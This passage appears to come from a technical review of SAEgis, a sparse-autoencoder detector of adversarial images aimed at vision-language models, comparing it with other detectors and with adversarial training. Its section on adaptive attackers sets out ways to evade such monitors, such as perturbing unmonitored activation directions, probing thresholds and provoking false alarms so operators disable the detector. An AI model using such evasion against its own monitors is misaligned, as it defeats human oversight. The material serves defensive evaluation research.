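The dense detector caught at least 99 of the 100 attacked images every time, but it also flagged an average of 47% of the clean ones. In the transfer from NIPS17 to Medical, it still had a higher F1 than SAEgis for all three attacks, but elsewhere its threshold was far too low.

A detector can still separate attacked images from clean ones when its threshold is too low. Suppose clean photographs score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and attacked photographs score 4 on average, with the same spread. A threshold of 2.05 flags 2% of the clean photographs and 97% of the attacked ones. If medical images all score 4 points higher, attacked or not, the same threshold flags 97% of the clean ones too. Raising it to 6.05 would restore the original performance.

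The published figures cannot distinguish this situation from one where clean and attacked images really do overlap. A threshold-free measure such as the AUC could, but Wang and colleagues report only one recall R and one false positive rate F for each test. The AUC is the area under a curve of recall against false positive rate. This curve never falls, so a single point on it gives only loose limits:

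R(1 − F) ≤ AUC ≤ 1 − F(1 − R)

In the transfer from Medical to LLaVA under FOA-Attack, the AUC of SAEgis is between 0.83 and 0.998, so it does separate perturbed inputs from clean ones in this test. The dense detector's AUC could be anywhere from 0.04 to 1, so it may separate them perfectly or not at all.

Sparsity might explain why SAEgis could keep the same threshold across different kinds of images. Cosine similarity uses every coordinate of the activation, including those that distinguish an X-ray from a holiday photograph. SAEgis counts activity only among 256 selected latents, so its count barely changes if a new kind of image mostly activates others. This would matter less to an operator who can recalibrate on clean images from each source.

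The two detectors also differ in how they select and combine their inputs. SAEgis discards most of the latents and ignores activation strength, while the dense baseline keeps every dimension and its magnitude. Applying the cosine rule to the full SAE code would help separate the effect of the representation from that of the scoring, as would measuring the AUC of a dense classifier trained with a penalty on large weights. Wang and colleagues report neither experiment.

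PIP's precision and recall imply exactly two false alarms per 100 clean images in all 27 tests, including every transfer to unfamiliar images. Even if the calibration and test images came from the same source, a threshold set on 100 calibration images would produce exactly two false alarms only about 19% of the time. Wang and colleagues say they set the threshold on separate calibration images, but the constant false-alarm rate suggests that they used the clean test images themselves.

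If so, PIP did not face the threshold problem that hurt the dense baseline. Its cross-domain recall of 70.4% would then show how well its signal carries over to a new domain at a 2% false positive rate, and a fair comparison would measure SAEgis and the dense baseline at that same rate. PIP may also have had too little training data, since it was trained on 100 attacked images, a fiftieth of the number Zhang and colleagues used.

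### Sparse and dense probes elsewhere

Researchers have tested SAE latents against well-trained dense classifiers most thoroughly on text. Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. They trained five kinds of classifier, including logistic regression and small neural networks, on the dense activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B. Their SAE classifiers used logistic regression on 16 or 128 selected latents.

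They then simulated a practitioner who tries every method, keeps the one with the best validation AUC, and applies it to the test data. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the practitioner chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks. Having the SAE option slightly lowered average test performance. It also brought no average gain when training examples were scarce or one class was rare, although good ready-made features ought to help in those conditions. When some of the training labels were deliberately flipped, a direct comparison found that SAE classifiers had no advantage over dense logistic regression.

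Tests with altered data are more relevant to the cross-domain question. On eight tasks with altered test examples, such as translated sentences or misspelt names, dense logistic regression usually generalised better than the SAE classifier. The latent for "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones, because it did not respond to the French phrase. Sparse latents are therefore not always robust to unfamiliar data, so the SAEgis result needs a more specific explanation.

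The same experiments show how much depends on the dense baseline. An earlier study at Anthropic, by Bricken and colleagues (2024), had found SAE classifiers slightly ahead on one dataset. It took the maximum of each latent over all tokens and did the same with each dense coordinate. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this works poorly for dense activations, whose individual coordinates have no particular meaning. They instead trained a dense classifier that learns which tokens to attend to:

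p = ( Σₜ wₜ xₜ ) · v, with wₜ = exp(xₜ·q) / Σᵤ exp(xᵤ·q)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, the learned vector q sets each token's weight, and the learned vector v determines what the classifier detects. On 60 of the tasks, SAE classifiers that pooled latents over tokens beat dense classifiers that used only the last token 19.6% of the time. When the dense classifiers could also pool over tokens, the figure dropped to 8.7%.

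SAEgis also pools evidence over many tokens, and the dense baseline it is compared with is simpler than any of these trained classifiers. The text experiments tested for concepts in ordinary sentences, so they don't show how well a trained dense classifier would detect perturbed images. But they do suggest that a better detector than the current baseline may be possible with dense activations.

Results on images are more favourable to SAEs. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) evaluated SAEs on vision embedding models, multimodal language models and image generators. They report that SAE features improve generalisation to unfamiliar data, which fits the cross-domain results of SAEgis. They also report that in the embedding models these features help to detect unfamiliar data. It is less clear that this helps an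 attack detector, which must not flag unfamiliar images that nobody has perturbed.

### Other detectors that use a frozen model

Autoencoders were used to detect adversarial inputs well before SAEgis. In *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020) trained dense autoencoders on several hidden layers of frozen image classifiers, using only clean images. For each layer they recorded the reconstruction error and the length of the latent vector. One version of the detector used an SVM trained on the full latent vectors of clean and attacked examples. Another used only the two recorded numbers per layer, modeled their usual values on clean images, and flagged inputs that deviated from them.

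When examples of the attack were available, the AUC ranged from 78% to 100% across five attacks, three datasets and two architectures. With only clean images, it ranged from 62% to 99% and was usually lowest on DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. The test sets included images with harmless noise and counted them as normal. The SAEgis experiments lacked this control.

Wójcik and colleagues found reconstruction error more informative than latent length, whereas in SAEgis reconstruction error barely differed between clean and attacked images. This may be because the autoencoders differ. A conventional autoencoder usually has fewer latents than inputs, so it can reproduce only the main patterns of clean data. The SAE at Qwen2.5-VL's projection layer has 16 latents for each dimension and can represent a much wider range of activations. The attacks and networks also differ, so this explanation is a conjecture.

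Reconstruction error has also worked for detecting jailbreaks in a VLM, using a method that first discards most of the information in the activations. In *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier at each layer to estimate the probability that a request is unsafe, which reduces each request to one probability per layer. A small autoencoder, trained on these probabilities for 320 safe requests, then flags any request whose probabilities it reconstructs badly.

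The average AUC over five jailbreak attacks was 0.9999 on each of three VLMs. Replacing the safety probabilities with raw activations from all layers lowered it to between 0.15 and 0.48, worse than guessing. An autoencoder on raw activations uses its capacity to represent everything in the image, so its error may have little to do with an attack.

These near-perfect scores partly reflect the choice of test data. The attacked requests began as unsafe questions, while the safe ones came from an unrelated benchmark, so a detector could tell them apart by subject matter. With safe requests from a different benchmark, the average AUC fell to between 0.97 and 0.98. The method would also have little to detect in an attack that makes a VLM describe an armchair as a sports car, because neither description is unsafe.

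HiddenDetect, by Jiang and colleagues (2025), has the same limitation. It measures how closely a VLM's hidden states align with a direction associated with refusing a request. In Liang and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its average AUC on the same attacks was 0.68 with the first set of safe requests and 0.82 with the second.

MirrorCheck, by Fares and colleagues (2024), is better suited to attacks on image descriptions. It passes the VLM's caption to an image generator and compares the generated picture with the original. If an attack makes the VLM describe the armchair as a sports car, the generated picture should show a car. Liang and colleagues measured an average AUC of only 0.49 for MirrorCheck on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but they tested it against jailbreaks, which need not change what the model identifies in the image. Their result is therefore a poor guide to how MirrorCheck would perform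 against M-Attack.

A detector can also look for disagreement between layers. If an attack makes a classifier mistake a lemon for a tomato, a linear probe's score for roundness may stay the same in the early layers but rise sharply near the output. Simple probes showed this pattern in exploratory tests on a few fruit images, but the method's detection rate is unknown. Someone must also choose and label suitable concepts in advance, which is much harder for a VLM that can describe anything.

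Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, give up on judging individual images. They compare a batch of recent inputs with a reference set of clean ones and ask whether the two differ more than chance would allow. One of their two measures is the spread of a classifier's features. With a Gaussian kernel k, a similarity that equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 with distance, the spread V of a set Z and the discrepancy VD between a reference set X and a batch Y are:

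V(Z) = 1 − average of k(z, z′) over pairs in Z

VD = ( V(X) − V(Y) )²

For the other measure, USAD adds random noise to each image several times and compares how the features vary. To set the threshold, it repeatedly shuffles the reference images and the batch together and recomputes the combined statistic. This procedure controls the false alarm rate for batches from the same source as the reference set.

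In trials with batches of ten images, all perturbed by PGD, USAD detected the attack every time. An earlier method that compares average features detected it in 29% of trials. With batches of 50, USAD detected 90% when two-fifths of the images were attacked, but 35% when one-fifth were. If one image in 1,000 is an attack, about 95% of 50-image batches contain none, and the rest nearly always contain just one. USAD is therefore better suited to detecting bursts of attacks than rare ones. Zhou and colleagues also warn that harmless changes in the inputs can trigger it.

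| Detector | Examples needed to build it | Extra work per input |
|---|---|---|
| SAEgis | Clean images and about 100 attacked ones | One to three SAE encoders |
| Dense baseline | Clean images and about 100 attacked ones | A few cosine similarities |
| PIP | 5,000 clean images and 5,000 attacked ones in the original | One extra question to the VLM |
| Layer-wise autoencoders | Clean images, and attacked ones for the SVM version | Several small autoencoders |
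| Probes for simple concepts | Images labelled by concept | A linear classifier per concept and layer |
| MirrorCheck | No attacked images | Generating and comparing an image |
| HiddenDetect | No attacked inputs | Comparing hidden states with one direction |
| Autoencoder on safety scores | Safe and unsafe requests | Linear classifiers and a small autoencoder |
| USAD | Clean reference images | Several noisy copies of each image, plus shuffling |

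Liang and colleagues timed three of these methods on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Their own method took 0.62 seconds per input, HiddenDetect 0.86 and MirrorCheck 2.16. For SAEgis, the size of the encoders gives a rough estimate of the compute required. On an image with 1,024 patches and 256 image tokens, the three encoders perform about 103 billion multiplications. A language model with three billion weights needs about 770 billion to process the same tokens. SAEgis therefore takes fairly little compute, but the dense baseline takes almost none and does not require training an SAE on half a million samples.

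SAEgis and the dense baseline can reject an image before the language model runs, because they read earlier layers. PIP needs the first word of an answer, and MirrorCheck needs a complete caption. But MirrorCheck uses only the VLM's output, so it is the only one of these methods that someone could apply to a commercial model without access to its internals.

### What the chosen latents explain

If the selected latents had recognisable meanings, people could use them to understand why a detector built on them flagged an input. Wang and colleagues report the overlaps and activation counts, but they do not show which images or image regions activate a given latent, or propose a meaning for any of the 256.

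Looking for a signal shared between image collections does not require an SAE. For each collection, subtracting the average clean activation from the average attacked one gives a direction in the dense space. A high cosine similarity between the directions for photographs and medical images would mean that the attacks shift the activations of both in a similar way. In 2,048 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about ±0.02.

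Examining individual latents could show what a detector responds to, which overlaps and counts cannot. In a task that involved telling ChatGPT's writing from human writing, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that achieved an AUC of 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation. The generated texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Similar inspection could show whether SAEgis responds to resizing or file compression. An operator could also check which latents caused a false alarm and remove those that respond to harmless texture.

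Dense classifiers can also be inspected to some extent. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their dense classifier over 2.8 million tokens of text and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation. But an SAE splits the evidence into many parts that can be inspected separately, while a linear classifier offers a single direction. The descriptions of those parts still need checking. One latent recognised places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatically generated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

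Zhang and colleagues replaced PIP's SVM with a decision tree that used only two of the 1,024 attention values. It caught 90% of attacks and flagged 15% of clean images as attacks. The tree's rule is easy to follow, but it does not explain why an attack changes those two values.

Intervening on the latents SAEgis selects would be more informative than describing them. Researchers could set these latents to zero on an attacked image, pass the altered activation to the rest of the VLM, and see whether it describes the original picture again. If it did, and zeroing 256 other latents with similar activity had no such effect, the selected latents would be part of how the attack works. If the description stayed wrong, they might only be side effects of the perturbation. Side effects would still be enough for detection, but an attacker might be able to remove them without weakening the attack.

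## Attackers who know about the detector

The attacks in the SAEgis tests only had to change how a VLM describes an image. An adaptive attack must also keep the detection score below the threshold. Wang and colleagues did not test SAEgis against one, so its recall of about 97% applies only to perturbations not designed to evade it.

### Three levels of knowledge

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, define a threat model by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For a detector, it helps to separate three levels of knowledge:

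| Attacker | What the attacker knows about the detector | Published SAEgis tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware | Nothing | All of them |
| Informed | The method, but not the trained SAEs, the selected latents or the threshold | None |
| Full access | Everything | None |

The attackers in the SAEgis tests also lacked the VLM's weights and worked on surrogate models instead.

An attacker can also know the model well and still be unaware of the detector. In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. They optimised one adversarial patch for each model and found SAE latents that became active when the patch appeared and inactive when it disappeared. Their detector, however, was a linear classifier on dense activations, which caught 82% to 85% of patched frames with a false alarm rate below 1%. The patch was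 meant only to disrupt the robot's actions, so this test also belongs in the first row of the table. They leave unfamiliar attacks to future work.

Wang and colleagues criticise earlier detection papers for not using the latest and strongest attacks, so they include M-Attack and FOA-Attack. This does not make their test adaptive, because the designers of both attacks were trying to fool VLMs that had no detector. Carlini and colleagues warn that running existing attacks, even state-of-the-art ones, is not enough because their designers tuned them against existing systems. M-Attack was not designed to evade SAEgis, but it still cut the single-layer detector's recall to 35% on one collection.

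More test images would not solve the problem either. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker searches for failures deliberately. Security depends on the worst input an attacker can find, which average recall on a fixed set of attacked images does not measure.

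### What happened to earlier detectors

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers. Some failed even when the attacker was unaware of them, and an attacker who targeted any one of the ten could evade it. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties the designers had used to tell adversarial examples from natural images were not in fact intrinsic to adversarial examples.

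It is also unclear whether every successful attack must activate the latents that SAEgis selects. The selected latents overlap across image collections, which suggests only that the tested attacks have something in common.

Researchers responded by setting stricter standards for evaluation. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. They compare it to the final evaluation of a model on held-out test data. Any later change to the defence requires a new adaptive attack.

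Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence. They consider success against such attackers a bare minimum, which is not evidence of how the defence will perform against later attacks. *Adversarial robustness via stochastic regularization of neural activation sensitivity* (2020) says adaptive evaluation is mandatory before publication, and calls a defence that fails it a form of "security by obscurity".

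Researchers can attempt an adaptive evaluation and still do it badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and others developed new attacks on thirteen published defences to check whether the original evaluations were adequate. They stress that some version of a technique may still improve robustness even if its evaluation was flawed. The same caution applies to sparse latents, whose value against an adaptive attacker is unknown.

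### How easily latents change in language models

The closest evidence comes from text. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, attacked the SAE codes of three language models. (This is not the team that designed M-Attack.) They changed or added a single token in short texts, most of them between 5 and 30 tokens long, and compared the most active latents before and after:

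overlap = |I(z) ∩ I(z′)| / k

Here I(z) is the set of the k most active latents for the original text, and I(z′) is the corresponding set for the altered text. Their overlap is 100% if they are identical. One adversarially chosen token reduced it to roughly 20–30%.

Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the dense activations to recognise a broad property of each text, such as whether a prompt was harmful or a headline was about business. The probes' miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points on the altered texts, and by less than one point in six of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. The activations evidently still encoded the property, although most of the leading latents had changed.

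This comparison between sparse and dense detectors is unfair because the attack targeted the latents rather than the probes. A probe also needs only one broad property to survive the attack, while the latent measure covers every leading latent. Attacking the probes directly might have raised their miss rate much further.

Harmless edits also reduced the overlap, which fell to between 66% and 73% when a language model replaced one word with a synonym. But the synonyms never switched the individually monitored latents on or off. Li and colleagues had chosen those latents for their especially high or low activations, so the changes were probably mostly among weakly active latents. SAEgis counts a latent as active however weak its activation is, so weak latents affect its score as much as strong ones.

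An adversarial token could also change individual latents, switching off about 90% of those chosen for that test, one at a time. Attacks still had some effect, though a weaker one, when transferred to a different language model. Li and colleagues conclude that SAE codes may be unsuitable for monitoring unless someone first removes the unreliable part of the signal. They add that this is not a verdict against SAEs, and that more computing power would probably make the attacks stronger.

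### What carries over to images

One of the three language models had TopK SAEs, the kind that SAEgis uses. A small shift in the activation can make such an SAE swap one latent for another. Perturbing an image also gives an attacker finer control than replacing a word, because each colour value can change separately.

An attacker trying to evade SAEgis, however, must change how the VLM interprets the image while keeping the selected latents' activations low. Li and colleagues instead changed the latents while leaving most of the text's meaning in place. Their closest experiment to the attacker's task switched off latents one at a time, not 256 together, and did not require the model's answer to change.

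A low overlap also need not mean a low count. Suppose an attacked image activates an average of 5 selected latents per token, and the threshold is 1.4. If three-quarters of the 64 active latents on each token were replaced at random, the expected count would be:

0.25 × 5 + 48 × 256 / 32,768 = 1.25 + 0.375 ≈ 1.6

SAEgis would still flag the image, despite an overlap of only about 25%. Conversely, the count would fall to the threshold if an average of 3.6 selected latents per token became inactive and unselected ones replaced them, even though the overlap would be about 94%. Whether an attacker can evade SAEgis depends on how far they can lower this count, and the text experiments did not measure this or anything similar.

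Averaging over image tokens may help the detector. Li and colleagues read the latents only at the last token, where one swap can make a visible difference. SAEgis averages over perhaps 256 positions, so unrelated changes partly cancel out. But a perturbation can affect all of these positions at once, and if an attacker coordinates the changes, they may not cancel.

A harmless change to an image could cause a false alarm if it favours the selected latents. Random turnover of 30% would not, because it would lower a clean image's count from 1 to about 0.85. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that SAE latents in vision-language models, including normally dormant ones, shift markedly on images with misleading text or complex backgrounds, so unusual latents can activate without any optimised perturbation.

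The text results apply more directly to an attacker who wants false alarms, which might make an operator distrust the detector and turn it off. This attacker has to activate the selected latents but doesn't need to fool the VLM, which is closer to what Li and colleagues did. Their attacks nearly doubled the overlap between a text's latents and those of an unrelated text. Nobody has tested SAEgis against this kind of attack either.

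### Robust detection implies robust classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that detection and classification are closely related tasks when the attacker can use any perturbation within a limit, although detection seems easier because a detector only has to notice that something is wrong.

The proof concerns a system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the same label or rejects. Rejecting the clean image counts as a failure, so a system that rejects everything is not robust. If a system is not robust at distance ε on a share β of images, one can construct from it a classifier that never rejects and that fails on at most a share β of images at distance ε/2.

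Take a system that is robust on x up to 16 colour steps (16/255). An attacker changes x by at most 8 steps to produce x̂. The new classifier then works as follows:

1. It runs the system on x̂ and returns the label if there is one.
2. If the system rejects x̂, the classifier searches all images within 8 steps of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and returns the label of that image.

The search always succeeds, because the clean image x is itself within 8 steps of x̂ and the system accepts it. The search may find some other image x′ first, but the label will still be correct. By the triangle inequality, the distance d satisfies:

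d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ 8 + 8 = 16

The guarantee therefore covers x′, so any label the system gives x′ is correct. The distance is halved because the attacker's change and the classifier's search each use up to 8 of the 16 steps. Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

The classifier is correct but far too slow to use. Changing each colour value by at most 8 steps gives it up to 17 possible settings, so an image 224 pixels square has roughly 10 to the power of 185,000 variants to search. An optimiser could avoid checking them one by one, but the problem has no efficient general solution when the system is a neural network. The construction needs no more training data than the original system.

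Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε, again with an impractical search. This detector may reject some clean images that the classifier labels correctly.

### Using the proof to check large claims

Researchers have measured robust classification for longer and more carefully than robust detection. Tramèr therefore suggests translating a detector's claim into the classifier it implies, and comparing that with the best known classifier. For a detector that guards a classifier, the translation uses a bound:

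β ≤ false positive rate + miss rate + the classifier's error on clean images

In the matched tests, the three-layer version of SAEgis had an average false positive rate of 2.2% and missed 3.0% of attacks. If it guarded an image classifier with a clean error of 20%, and these rates held for every possible perturbation up to 16/255, the combined system would be robust on at least 100 − 2.2 − 3.0 − 20 = 74.8% of images. That would imply the existence of a classifier with 74.8% accuracy under attack at 8/255. The bound may count the same image more than once, so the true figure could be higher but not lower.

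The adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers in Tramèr's survey had an accuracy of 30% at 5/255 and 5% at 13/255. Those classifiers date from 2019, but 74.8% at 8/255 would have been a very large improvement on them. Wang and colleagues state no perturbation limit and don't claim that their rates hold in the worst case. The rates can still be correct for the attacks they used. The calculation only shows what else would have to be true for the same rates to hold against every attack.

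Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than any then known. One claimed 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a distance that implied a classifier better than the best then known, which reached 30%. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks. One was tested against adaptive attacks but still implied a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy, where the best known classifier reached 10%, which suggests the attacks were too weak.

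Defences with mathematically certified robustness fit the proof much better. On CIFAR-10, a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255, and a certified classifier reached 39% at half that distance. When both distances were doubled, the detector reached 32% and the classifier 33%. A weak attack cannot inflate certified results, so the close match supports Tramèr's view that detection offers little more than the factor of two in distance.

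The proof does not rule out robust detection. An impractically slow classifier could in principle be much more robust than a fast one, which would make a strong detector less surprising. Tramèr doubts that slow classifiers have this advantage, because existing evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by a shortage of data than of computing power. Adversarially trained classifiers can already reach 100% accuracy on attacked versions of their CIFAR-10 training images, so the difficulty is in generalising to new images.

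The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, but the usual measure for adversarial patches violates it. If one image differs from x by a patch in the top left corner and another differs from x by a patch in the bottom right, the two images differ from each other in both corners, so no single small patch can turn one into the other. Applying the result to a VLM that writes free text would also require a rule for which descriptions are correct.

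### Secrecy, several layers and higher costs

Assuming that the attacker does not have the SAE changes the threat model, and Tramèr's proof does not cover attackers with limited knowledge. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule in cryptography that a system should remain secure even when the attacker knows how it works. They accept a small secret, like an encryption key, if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by sending queries.

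SAEgis only partly satisfies these conditions. Wang and colleagues say they will release the trained SAE weights, so an operator who wants secrecy would have to train new ones, on about half a million samples each time. Selecting new latents from the same SAE takes much less work, but the selections for different image collections overlapped substantially, so an attacker who repeated the procedure on public images might recover many of the same latents. A service that rejects flagged images also reveals information about the threshold with every response.

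Keeping the SAE's weights secret could still make attacks harder, because an informed attacker would have to train a substitute SAE and hope that the perturbation also evades the real one. Transfer attacks on VLMs show that withholding a model's weights does not reliably protect it. They do not show how well evasion would transfer between separately trained SAEs, but researchers could test this.

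Using several layers gives the attacker more conditions to satisfy. This helped greatly against unfamiliar attacks in the SAEgis tests, but those attacks were not designed to evade the detector. Because the detector averages the counts across layers, a low count at one layer can offset a high count at another. A separate threshold for each layer would require the attacker to stay below all three, but if each threshold flagged 2% of clean images, the combined false positive rate could be as high as 6%.

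An attacker might still evade the detector by changing activations in directions that the monitored latents don't respond to. At the projection layer, 256 latents respond to at most 256 independent directions out of 2,048, so an activation could move in at least 1,792 dimensions without directly affecting them. Each of the two vision blocks has at least 1,024 such dimensions. Evasion may be difficult, because an attacker controls pixels rather than activations and must also change the VLM's answer, but monitoring 256 latents per layer cannot rule it out.

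A detector can still be useful if it makes attacks harder, even if attackers can evade it. Carlini and Wagner's study of ten detectors gives some support for this, since attackers on simple datasets needed slightly larger perturbations to evade them. An operator may also face many people who reuse published attacks without knowing about the detector. Filtering these out is useful, though it is little evidence that the detector would stop determined attackers.

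How much harder a detector makes an attack depends on what happens after an alarm. If each attack has an independent 3% chance of being missed, an attacker who submits 100 different attacked images has a 95% chance of getting at least one past the detector, without knowing anything about it. Some of the images that pass may not fool the VLM. If the operator suspends an account after its first alarm, the attacker will usually have only one attempt.

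### What a convincing evaluation would report

An evaluation of SAEgis would need to state the perturbation limit, the attacker's goal, and which parts of the vision-language model (VLM) and the detector the attacker can access. Vashagh and Razavi-Far show that such tests are feasible for detectors on frozen VLMs. They gave attackers white-box access to the model and studied attacks that account for their detector.

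The main result should be the share of attacked images that both fool the VLM and pass the detector, because recall alone can mislead. Suppose one detector flags 60 of 100 attacked images, and only 10 of the 40 it misses fool the VLM. A second detector flags 90, and all 10 it misses fool the VLM. The second detector has higher recall, 90% versus 60%, but the attacker succeeds 10 times against each.

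An evaluation should report this share at a range of perturbation limits and false positive rates. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the limit until attacks succeed every time, since an attack that fails even with unlimited changes is probably faulty. They also recommend plotting the trade-off between rejecting attacks and rejecting clean inputs. For SAEgis, that plot would show whether a stricter threshold could offset an adaptive attacker's gains.

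Reporting each attack's success rate separately can understate the danger. If one attack succeeds on images 1 to 40 of a 100-image test set and another on images 31 to 70, each has a success rate of 40%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on 70%. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend scoring each image by the attack that works best on it.

Evaluators would also need to check that their attacks work properly. The SAEgis count changes in jumps as latents become active or inactive, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A standard gradient attack might fail for this reason alone, a problem called gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues suggest comparing gradient attacks with ones that use no gradients. The gradient-free attacks should normally do worse, so if they do better, the gradient attack has probably missed perturbations that work.

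Testing the dense baseline against equally determined attackers would show whether sparsity makes evasion easier or harder, which the text experiments did not settle. Attacking one SAE and testing the resulting images on a separately trained one would measure how much keeping the SAE secret protects the detector. Releasing the SAEs, the selected latents and the code would let other researchers try stronger attacks.

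## Detection compared with adversarial training

SAEgis leaves the VLM as vulnerable as before, so an attacked image that gets past the detector can still change the model's answer. Adversarial training tries to make the model itself less vulnerable. The SAEgis experiments did not include an adversarially trained model, so comparing the two approaches means combining results from different models, attacks and perturbation sizes.

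### The training objective

Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst perturbation an attacker could find within a limit ε:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over the training examples. For each image x, the inner maximisation searches for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most, usually with PGD. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the perturbed image. Since the weights keep changing, each update needs new perturbations.

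Adversarial training with PGD takes much more computation than ordinary training. An ordinary update takes about three units of computation: one for the forward pass, one to carry gradients back through the activations and one to compute the gradients of the weights. A PGD step needs only the first two. With K PGD steps per image, an update takes about (2K + 3)/3 times as much computation as an ordinary one, or 7.7 times as much for K = 10.

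Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on clean images. Suppose a classifier can use one strong input, which is +1 or −1 and matches the label on 90% of images. It can also use 100 weak inputs, each with a mean of 0.02 in the direction of the correct label and a standard deviation of 0.1. If the weak inputs vary independently, their sum has a mean of 2 in the correct direction and a standard deviation of 1. An attacker who can shift every input by 0.04 can move that sum by 4 in the wrong direction but cannot change the sign of the strong input.

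| Inputs the classifier uses | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 faint inputs | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| The strong input | 90% | 90% |

Of these two classifiers, ordinary training favours the first and adversarial training the second, which gives up 7.7 points of clean accuracy.

### Robust vision encoders

In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the SAEgis team) consider adversarial training of a whole VLM from scratch impractical because it needs too much computation and data. The usual alternative is adversarial fine-tuning, which continues training a pretrained vision encoder on attacked images. The encoder is most often CLIP's, because many VLMs use it.

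*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) identifies TeCoA, from 2023, as the first adversarial fine-tuning method for CLIP. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its embedding, a vector that summarises the image, with the embeddings of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". TeCoA perturbs ImageNet images so that they no longer match the right phrase, then trains the encoder to restore the match. Later methods changed the training data and the target.

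| Method | Training data | What the attacked image should match |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | ImageNet pictures with class labels | A phrase that names its class |
| FARE | Pictures without labels | The features of the clean picture |
| DAFT | Pictures with captions | The features of the clean picture, and its own caption |
| AdvFLYP | One million pictures with text from the web | Its own text |

The first loss term in DAFT, a method by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, penalises the squared distance ‖F₀(x) − F(x + δ)‖², where F₀ is the original encoder, F is the encoder being trained, x is the clean image and x + δ is the attacked image. The second term moves the attacked image's embedding towards its own caption and away from the most similar other caption in the batch.

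The first target helps to explain why a robust encoder can replace the original in a trained VLM. If the new encoder gives an attacked image nearly the same features that the old one gave the clean image, the rest of the VLM can use them without retraining. The DAFT team fine-tuned CLIP once and used the resulting encoder in LLaVA. They report that their method was more robust than earlier ones at classifying images, captioning them and answering questions about them.

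In one of their examples, LLaVA was asked to name the ride in an attacked picture of a Ferris wheel. It answered "None" with the original encoder, "Carousel" with TeCoA, "Bus" with FARE and "Ferris wheel" with DAFT. This shows that a partly robust model can still give a wrong answer with no warning to the user, though one hand-picked example is not evidence of average performance.

Fine-tuning can also damage what the encoder already does well. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier methods noticeably weakened CLIP's ability to classify images without task-specific training, and that their robustness carried over poorly to other kinds of images. The paper attributes this partly to class labels, which pull many different pictures of dogs towards a single phrase. Its method, AdvFLYP, pairs each picture with its own text, as CLIP's original training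 did. An extended version adds two penalties for drifting from the original model and from the clean image. The penalty on match scores between images and texts mainly improved robustness, and the one on image features mainly preserved clean accuracy.

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* tested encoders on naturally difficult images without optimised pixel changes. Robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases. An operator who switches to a robust encoder may therefore lose accuracy on the unusual images that users are likely to send.

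The perturbations in these studies are also small. Xing and colleagues give 1/255 as an example of a typical limit, and the DAFT examples use 2/255. An encoder that withstands 2/255 could fail completely at 16/255, the limit in the attack on Bard. Detectors may instead struggle with small perturbations, since PIP missed most of the fainter ones.

Robustness also depends on the type of perturbation. Stevinson and colleagues, summarising research on larger models, write that the gains from adversarial training remain largely specific to the attack used in training. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit with ordinary image corruptions. They fine-tuned copies of an image classifier, ViT-B/16, on 10,000 ImageNet pictures with either Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise. They call this adversarial training,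 but they did not optimise the blur or noise to fool the model, so the study is only indirect evidence about attacks.

Fine-tuning on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred pictures from 64.9% to 75.3%. It helped little or not at all with noise, and fine-tuning on noise helped little or not at all with blur. Accuracy on unaltered pictures barely changed, so not every kind of robustness training causes the loss of clean accuracy that other researchers report.

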